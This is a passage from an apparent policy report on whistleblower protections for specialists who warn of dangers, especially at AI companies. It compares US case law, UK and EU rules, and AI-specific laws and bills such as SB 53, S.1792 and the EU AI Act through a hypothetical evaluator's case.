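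Specialists' warnings can meet the danger test. A 1978 Senate report quoted by the Federal Circuit gives the example of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The engineer does not have to say how likely an accident is. The Federal Circuit also listed earlier decisions in favour of employees. In one, an employee who designed body armour had reported that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. In another, an employee had objected to handing safety management for the transport of nuclear weapons to people without the right training. In these cases the employee could identify a specific problem and explain how it would lead to failure.

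A new kind of hazard is harder to fit into the three factors, as some of the warnings described earlier show.

| Warning | How likely | How soon | How grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers on the parkway | Already happening | Now | Accidents on one road |
| Boisjoly on the O-rings | Unknown at the time; a later estimate was at least 13% | The next morning | Seven deaths |
| Rocha on the foam strike | Unknown without photographs | About two weeks | Seven deaths |
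| Coxon on the race to build self-improving AI | Experts disagree widely | Unknown | Possibly everyone's death |

Of the last three, only Rocha worked for the federal government, but their cases show what helps a warning pass the test. Boisjoly and Rocha could not give a probability, but each could name the part, the mechanism and the date, so a court would probably have found the danger specific. Coxon's warning concerns by far the largest harm but is the weakest on the other two factors.

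The court did not say how to weigh the factors against one another. A judge could multiply the probability of the harm by its severity. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to 100 deaths on average, which is worse than two certain deaths on a road. But a judge who rejects any warning about an improbable harm, without considering its severity, will protect only the warning about the road. Judges have a reason to be strict, because almost anyone can describe a catastrophe that is not quite impossible. Still, the law then gives the least protection to warnings when wrongly dismissing them would do the most harm.

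*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Congress has extended the same wording to employees of federal contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that it would work well for AI, because the form and timing of the risks are hard to predict and experts assess them very differently. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard would help with hazards of unknown probability, but it would also cover many more false alarms, so it suits confidential reports better than public ones.

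Illinois has relaxed the requirement that the belief seem reasonable to an observer. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the state's statute, which protects any employee in Illinois with a "good faith belief" in a substantial and specific danger. On its face, this wording requires the belief to be sincere but not reasonable, which helps a specialist whose reasoning nobody else can follow, as long as she can say what the danger is.

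### Disputes over policy and science

Managers can describe almost any safety warning as a disagreement about policy, because spending more on safety means spending less on something else. In *Lachance v. White*, the Federal Circuit wrote that the Whistleblower Protection Act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". White eventually lost in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), where the same court held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if no reasonable person could dispute that it was a mistake.

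Most specialists with a disputed warning would fail that standard, since disagreement from competent colleagues is good evidence that the question is debatable. The Merit Systems Protection Board at first used it against Chambers. The Federal Circuit corrected the board in 2008, holding that a danger to the public is a separate category with its own test. An employee may therefore criticise a policy that reasonable people support and still be protected for what she reveals about its dangers.

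The line is hard to draw when the dispute is scientific. Law360 (2024) reported that in May 2024 the Federal Circuit ruled against a former paediatrician and epidemiologist at the Environmental Protection Agency who had publicly called its plan to reduce lead in drinking water inadequate. In the 1978 Senate report, a very similar example illustrated what the law would not cover, an employee of the same agency who says in general terms that it is not doing enough to protect the environment.

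An expert on lead would probably be safer naming one town, the level in its water and the number of children who drink it. Yet a weak national plan could harm far more children than the water in one town. The rule encourages specialists to report the part of a problem they can specify, much as Hunt's ventilator engineer went to the regulator about a forged test report rather than about the operating system.

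### When warning people is the specialist's job

Korbak told OpenAI that talking to METR was his job, an answer that would have weakened his position under some laws. Lawyers call a warning that someone gives as part of their ordinary work "duty speech". In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The Federal Circuit had already excluded much duty speech from the Whistleblower Protection Act, reasoning that an employee who reports a problem through normal channels is only doing the work the agency pays for.

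This theory would perversely give safety staff, whom an organisation hires to find hazards, the least protection when they find one. Congress rejected it for federal employees in 2012. They can now be protected for warning their own supervisor, even if the warning is spoken and the supervisor already knew about the hazard. The law here is broader than the definition of whistleblowing used so far in this report.

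A stricter rule still applies to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. When they report something in the normal course of that job, they must prove that the agency acted in reprisal, whereas other employees need only show that the report contributed to the agency's decision. In a 2022 case, the Merit Systems Protection Board refused to apply this rule to a man whose main job was something else. The Board later held that the rule does not stop anyone from bringing an appeal and matters only when the case is decided on its merits.

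The extra burden can still determine the outcome of a case. In *Kim Farrington v. Department of Transportation*, the Merit Systems Protection Board found that Farrington had made her disclosures in the normal course of her duties and had not proved reprisal. She appealed on the question of whether the board had failed to protect Federal Aviation Administration staff who take part in accident investigations, according to the Fed Circuit Blog's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation*. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in February 2025 without giving reasons.

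The exception may or may not cover a federal employee who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Most people would not describe finding a flaw in a machine as finding wrongdoing. But the Federal Circuit (2017) has described a danger to public health and safety as one of the act's categories of wrongdoing, and an agency's lawyers would surely cite that description.

In private companies, whether the law protects reports made as part of an employee's job depends on the statute. Both women at Parexel were responsible for accurate data, and the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board still let their case go ahead. California's general whistleblower law, which covers most people who work on frontier AI models, expressly applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. But as LawAI points out, it protects only reports that a law or regulation was violated, so it does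 not protect a safety researcher who reports that a lawful model is dangerous.

### The UK and EU rules

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers disclosures about a danger to anyone's health or safety, without requiring a broken rule or a "substantial and specific" danger. The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), which sets minimum rules for member states, covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, transport and nuclear safety. Both laws set stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling the employer.

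| | UK act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, miscarriages of justice and cover-ups | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules |
| Belief needed to tell the employer | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show one of these, and that disclosure is in the public interest | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it |
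| Belief needed to tell a regulator | Also a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | The same as for the employer |
| When the worker may tell the public | After telling the employer or regulator, or if the worker reasonably fears reprisals or, where no regulator is responsible, a cover-up; or at once if the matter is exceptionally serious | After a regulator has failed to act in time, usually three months; or at once if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the regulator would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work |

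The UK act adds two general conditions for telling the public. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, including the choice of whom to tell.

British tribunals have also had to decide whose view of what is reasonable counts. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a routine operation. A layperson might reasonably believe that someone had been negligent, but an experienced surgeon who knows the risks of the operation and what happened during it might not. Judging a belief in light of what its holder knows is close to the Sarbanes-Oxley test, and both approaches can count against an expert as well as for her.

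A low probability of injury may be less of an obstacle under the UK wording than under *Chambers*. A worker may report that someone's safety "is likely to be endangered". In a case about breaches of legal duties, a tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. But on one reading of the safety provision, the danger has to be likely, not the injury. A crew with a 13% chance of dying is in danger even though it will probably survive.

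If British law had applied to the Challenger launch, Boisjoly could have called NASA's leaders or even a reporter that night, because the matter was exceptionally serious. A tribunal would then have asked whether choosing the reporter was reasonable. Under the EU directive, he could have gone straight to the press because the danger was imminent, but only if the launch breached a rule or defeated the rule's purpose. Mulloy maintained that it breached none.

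## Laws written for people who work on AI

The *Right to Warn* letter argued that whistleblower laws overlooked dangers that were not yet illegal. California and the European Union now have rules to protect people who report AI companies. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025), would add national protection. New York covers many of the same people under a general law that does not mention AI.

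| | Who | What they may report | To whom | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage risk at a frontier AI company | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Legal fees and a temporary court order, besides what general employment law allows |
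| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, freelancers and people who work for contractors | Breaches of the act | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Full compensation, under national law |
| New York labour law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
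| S.1792 (not yet law) | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, damages, and legal and expert witness fees |

Suppose an AI company hires an evaluator on a six-month contract to test whether its new model could help someone attack hospital equipment. She finds that the model is unusually good at recovering when an attack fails. She thinks a criminal could use it to make infusion pumps overdose patients, and that ten or twenty people might die before a hospital noticed. The managers know little about medical devices and don't understand her concern. As far as she knows, they have broken no rule, and they plan to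 release the model next month.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. The law's whistleblower section protects these companies' California employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, but the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

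As a contractor, the evaluator has no protection under this section unless a court decides that the company was really her employer. Even as an employee, she could not show that her hazard reaches the threshold. A higher death toll might not be enough either, because SB 53 also requires the harm to come about in one of several listed ways, including weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes its developer's control, and cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously. The list would probably not cover harm by a criminal who used the model as an assistant and directed each step. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide for AIWI, recommends leaving the list open so that people can report any route to disaster.

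A threshold keeps minor complaints out of a law about catastrophes. But it requires specialists to estimate the size of the harm, which they often cannot do. It also excludes hazards that kill a few people at a time. The Therac-25 injured its patients one by one, so even if a hospital physicist had correctly predicted every accident, the number of victims would still have been far below the threshold of 50.

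The evaluator should look harder for a broken rule. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they fail to follow it. If the framework promises tests on medical equipment and the company skipped them, the evaluator can report a violation. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report one, but not true contractors.

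These larger developers must also let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and send whoever reported monthly updates on the investigation. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use this channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still be unprotected if managers guessed who they were.

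No retaliation case under SB 53 appears to have reached a published ruling by early December 2026. The attorney general's November suit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face breach. The lack of rulings after eleven months is hard to interpret. It could mean that companies are obeying the law or that very few people qualify to use it.

### The EU AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers both freelancers and people who work under a contractor's supervision, so it would cover the evaluator in either case if her contract came under EU law.

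The evaluator would still have to report a breach, but the AI Act makes one easier to find. Companies with the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model without dealing with a serious danger may itself break the law. The act sets no minimum number of deaths, but it defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact that can spread at scale, so she should describe a weakness in pumps across Europe, not an attack on one hospital. The company would probably answer that it had assessed the risk and disagreed with her. The directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the assessment was inadequate.

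In January, Kodama and Chen expected this protection to become enforceable in August 2026. It is unclear whether it did so on time in every member state, because a directive takes effect through national laws, and some of those laws list the EU rules they cover.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may fit the evaluator's case better than Article 87. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for the company, has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and takes it to the authorities. The promise covers contractors and applies even if there has been no breach. But it is part of how a company shows regulators that it complies with the AI Act, and a contractor who lost her job probably could not sue on it directly.

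The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for reports. The tool opened before Article 87 was due to apply, so its first users could report a breach of the act but did not yet have the article's protection. The tool should suit technical warnings, because the people who receive them oversee these models as their main work. Staff at a general fraud hotline would first have to find someone who does that work.

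### New York's general law

Section 740 of New York's labour law protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The practice does not have to break any rule, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers individual contractors who are not employers. If the evaluator works in New York, her best protection in the United States therefore comes from a law that was not written for AI.

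She would have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as for imminent and serious danger. She has time to tell a supervisor because the release is a month away. The company's best argument would be that the danger she reports is speculative, since a criminal still has to choose to use the model. She can reply by naming the pumps, the method of attack and the release date.

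*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is another exception, because its statute also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law much like SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and write more detailed safety frameworks. Section 740 already protects people who report a broken rule, so the act will affect whistleblowers mainly by adding rules that this protection covers.

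### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced S.1792 in May 2025. The bill would prohibit employers from firing, demoting, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone for a protected report. The whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not ruled within 180 days, could seek a jury trial in federal court. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. An employer that lost would also pay for the whistleblower's expert witnesses, which matters when a judge needs an expert to understand the evidence.

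S.1792 would cover the evaluator as an independent contractor, and it sets no minimum level of harm. But it would protect her report of a danger only if the report also concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. The laws for federal employees and New York workers don't have this requirement.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete this phrase. They argue that whistleblowers would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, that no federal whistleblower law defines an appropriate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any token measure. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects a report about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The evaluator would need good reason to think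 that the company's response was inadequate, but she would not have to prove it.

A more serious problem arises the first time she warns a manager. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading it has not failed to respond, and her warning might not be protected. A court might read the bill more generously, since its sponsors clearly meant to protect internal reports. But specialists should not have to depend on that when they take the step almost everyone agrees should come first. Deleting the phrase would solve this problem too.

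The evaluator would have less protection if she worked for an outside evaluation organisation such as METR. S.1792 would stop her own employer from punishing her, but as Gitau and colleagues point out, she is not employed by the AI company. That company could respond to her report by cutting off her access or ending its partnership with her organisation. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and applying the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work. This would help the evaluators who now work inside OpenAI under its November agreements.

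Legislators have good reason to settle in advance which workers a whistleblower law covers. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to include subsidiaries, but the change came too late to help people whose cases had already failed.

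In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S.1792 already covered them. S.1792 is before the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter supporting it, according to the Office of Sen. Grassley.

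Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that disputes over military spending and Iran had made its future uncertain. In early December, AI workers therefore still had no federal whistleblower law of their own. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

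### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state rules

Another federal bill could weaken existing state protections. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set national safety rules for developers of the most capable models. It grew out of their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they split into separate bills. That draft would, for three years, have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law.

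The FRONTIER Act's own wording is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave laws of general application alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's section 740, the evaluator's best protection, is such a law and would probably survive.

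The FRONTIER Act's effect on SB 53 is harder to predict. SB 53's ban on retaliation might also survive, because it is not obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incidents. But if the Act displaced California's transparency rules, nobody could report a breach of them, and employees would lose the easier of SB 53's two routes to protection. S.1792 could make up for this loss. Gitau and colleagues criticise it for covering breaches of federal law but not state law, because most AI rules are currently state ones. If Congress passed both bills, however, S.1792 would protect reports about the new federal safety rules nationwide.

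Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of standards instead of a different one in each state, as Representative Scott Peters put it in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. In November Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would be better for whistleblowers, but courts would have to decide which law was more protective. SB 53, for example, gives whistleblowers an anonymous channel but sets a high threshold for harm, and a federal law might do neither.

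Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and protect employees who disclose problems. He objects to a three-year ban, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### AIWI's guide and agencies that can judge a report

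The guide by Ganz and Koch covers seven areas, from who should be protected to what agencies should publish about the reports they receive. Most of it adapts existing standards, such as those of Transparency International, to AI. Its protections would meet the evaluator's needs because they cover contractors, the staff of outside evaluators, and people who report a danger when nobody has broken a rule. Its test for a belief is whether someone with similar expertise could reasonably share it, which is fairer to a specialist whose managers cannot follow her reasoning.

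Its most important recommendation for such a specialist is that agencies receiving reports about AI must have, or have ready access to, enough technical expertise to evaluate them. Ganz and Koch warn that the capacity to respond may otherwise be weak. None of the American laws and bills described here would guarantee that expertise. SB 53 sends reports to the attorney general, whose staff are mostly lawyers, and S.1792 would protect a report to any member of Congress, few of whom employ anyone who could test a model.

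A rough calculation shows how much expertise could help. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports a year, of which 10 describe real hazards, and has the staff to investigate 20. If nobody there can tell the reports apart, it will pick 20 more or less at random and find about two of the hazards. An expert who recognises 80% of real hazards and wrongly passes 5% of the other reports would select 8 real hazards and 4 or 5 false alarms, so the agency would find four times as many hazards with fewer investigations. An expert would probably be less accurate about a new kind of danger, but even a mediocre expert would do much better than chance.

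The guide does not explain how an agency would recruit such people. Frontier AI companies pay far more than governments do, and many outside experts have worked for one of the companies, own shares in it or hope to work there. If an agency asked one of these experts to judge the evaluator's report, the expert might repeat the managers' view. A standing panel could help if its members declared their interests and could order a test when they disagreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels are a partial model.

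The Department of Labor would also need expertise to decide under S.1792 whether the evaluator's belief was reasonable. An official who knew nothing about infusion pumps could easily judge a belief unreasonable because it was unfamiliar.

Ganz and Koch describe whistleblower protections as extremely effective. According to figures they cite, these protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Like the earlier figure of 17% for employees at large US companies, these are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how often each method succeeds. The case for protecting AI workers rests on their seeing dangers that nobody outside the company can see, so it doesn't depend on these figures.

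AIWI's documents also differ on whether the law should protect disclosures to the public. The guide advises against this in the United States, on the grounds that there is no precedent. The analysis of S.1792, which AIWI published the same month and which Ganz and Koch helped write, asks Congress to protect such disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The analysis also calls this unprecedented, but the courts protected Teresa Chambers for telling The Washington Post about accidents on the parkway, so there is a precedent for federal employees. The analysis has the better position, because without such a law a specialist whom every official channel has ignored would have to choose between staying silent and losing all protection.

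Compensation is another gap. Self-reported figures in the guide put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If courts left equity out of back pay, doubling the back pay would give an engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, which is about one year's normal pay with nothing extra for the retaliation. It also wouldn't replace equity from earlier years, which can be worth several times a salary. AIWI wants the law to mention equity explicitly. It also wants temporary permission to stay in the country for foreign employees, who may lose their visas along with their jobs. A contractor without equity would gain more from the ban on blacklisting, since her income depends on the next contract.

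### The case against wider protection

S.1792 would cover any employer in interstate commerce, not only frontier AI companies. It defines AI to include most machine learning, with an exception for common products such as word processors. A small clinic that used AI to sort X-rays would be covered, and might need a lawyer to defend an ordinary dismissal. SB 53 avoids this problem by applying only to companies that train the largest models.

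Differences between states add to the expense. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent AI rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from a state, as Keith reports. His examples concerned age checks and definitions of AI products. The argument is weaker for whistleblowing, because a company that doesn't retaliate complies with every state's ban on retaliation. Anonymous channels and notices to staff cost money, but a company can run one system that meets the strictest standard.

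Trade secrets are a stronger objection. To explain why the model recovers so well from failed attacks, the evaluator might have to reveal how the company trained it. S.1792 would let her tell any of the 535 members of Congress or their committees. A leak could help a rival or a foreign government, and her evidence might teach someone to attack the pumps. She might keep her job under S.1792 and still be sued, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not give her immunity for revealing a lawful design.

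This objection is a reason to limit who receives the details, but not what people may report. Congress could create one secure office with its own technical staff and give immunity to anyone who reported there in confidence. Members of Congress could still learn that a warning existed and ask what the office had done about it. The guide recommends immunity for protected disclosures in general, but immunity would be easier to justify for reports to an office that can keep them secret.

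Wider protection would also bring more unfounded claims, as it did in the Hamburg experiment, and AIWI's proposals could strengthen the incentive to make them. Under these proposals, the law would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, and a company could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. An employee who expected to lose their job could report a vague danger and gain a strong position in the dispute. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, so it might keep or pay off an underperforming employee rather than risk a trial.

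These incentives are a reason for caution about the presumption and the fines, but a much weaker reason to reject the danger standard. California's general employment law already includes a 90-day presumption, which a company can rebut by showing that it had planned the dismissal before the report. Someone who invents a danger has no reasonable belief in it, so the law would not protect them if a court could tell. But a court may not be able to tell a dishonest claim from an honest one that only a specialist could understand. Expert advice would help the company if the claim were dishonest and the evaluator if it were honest.
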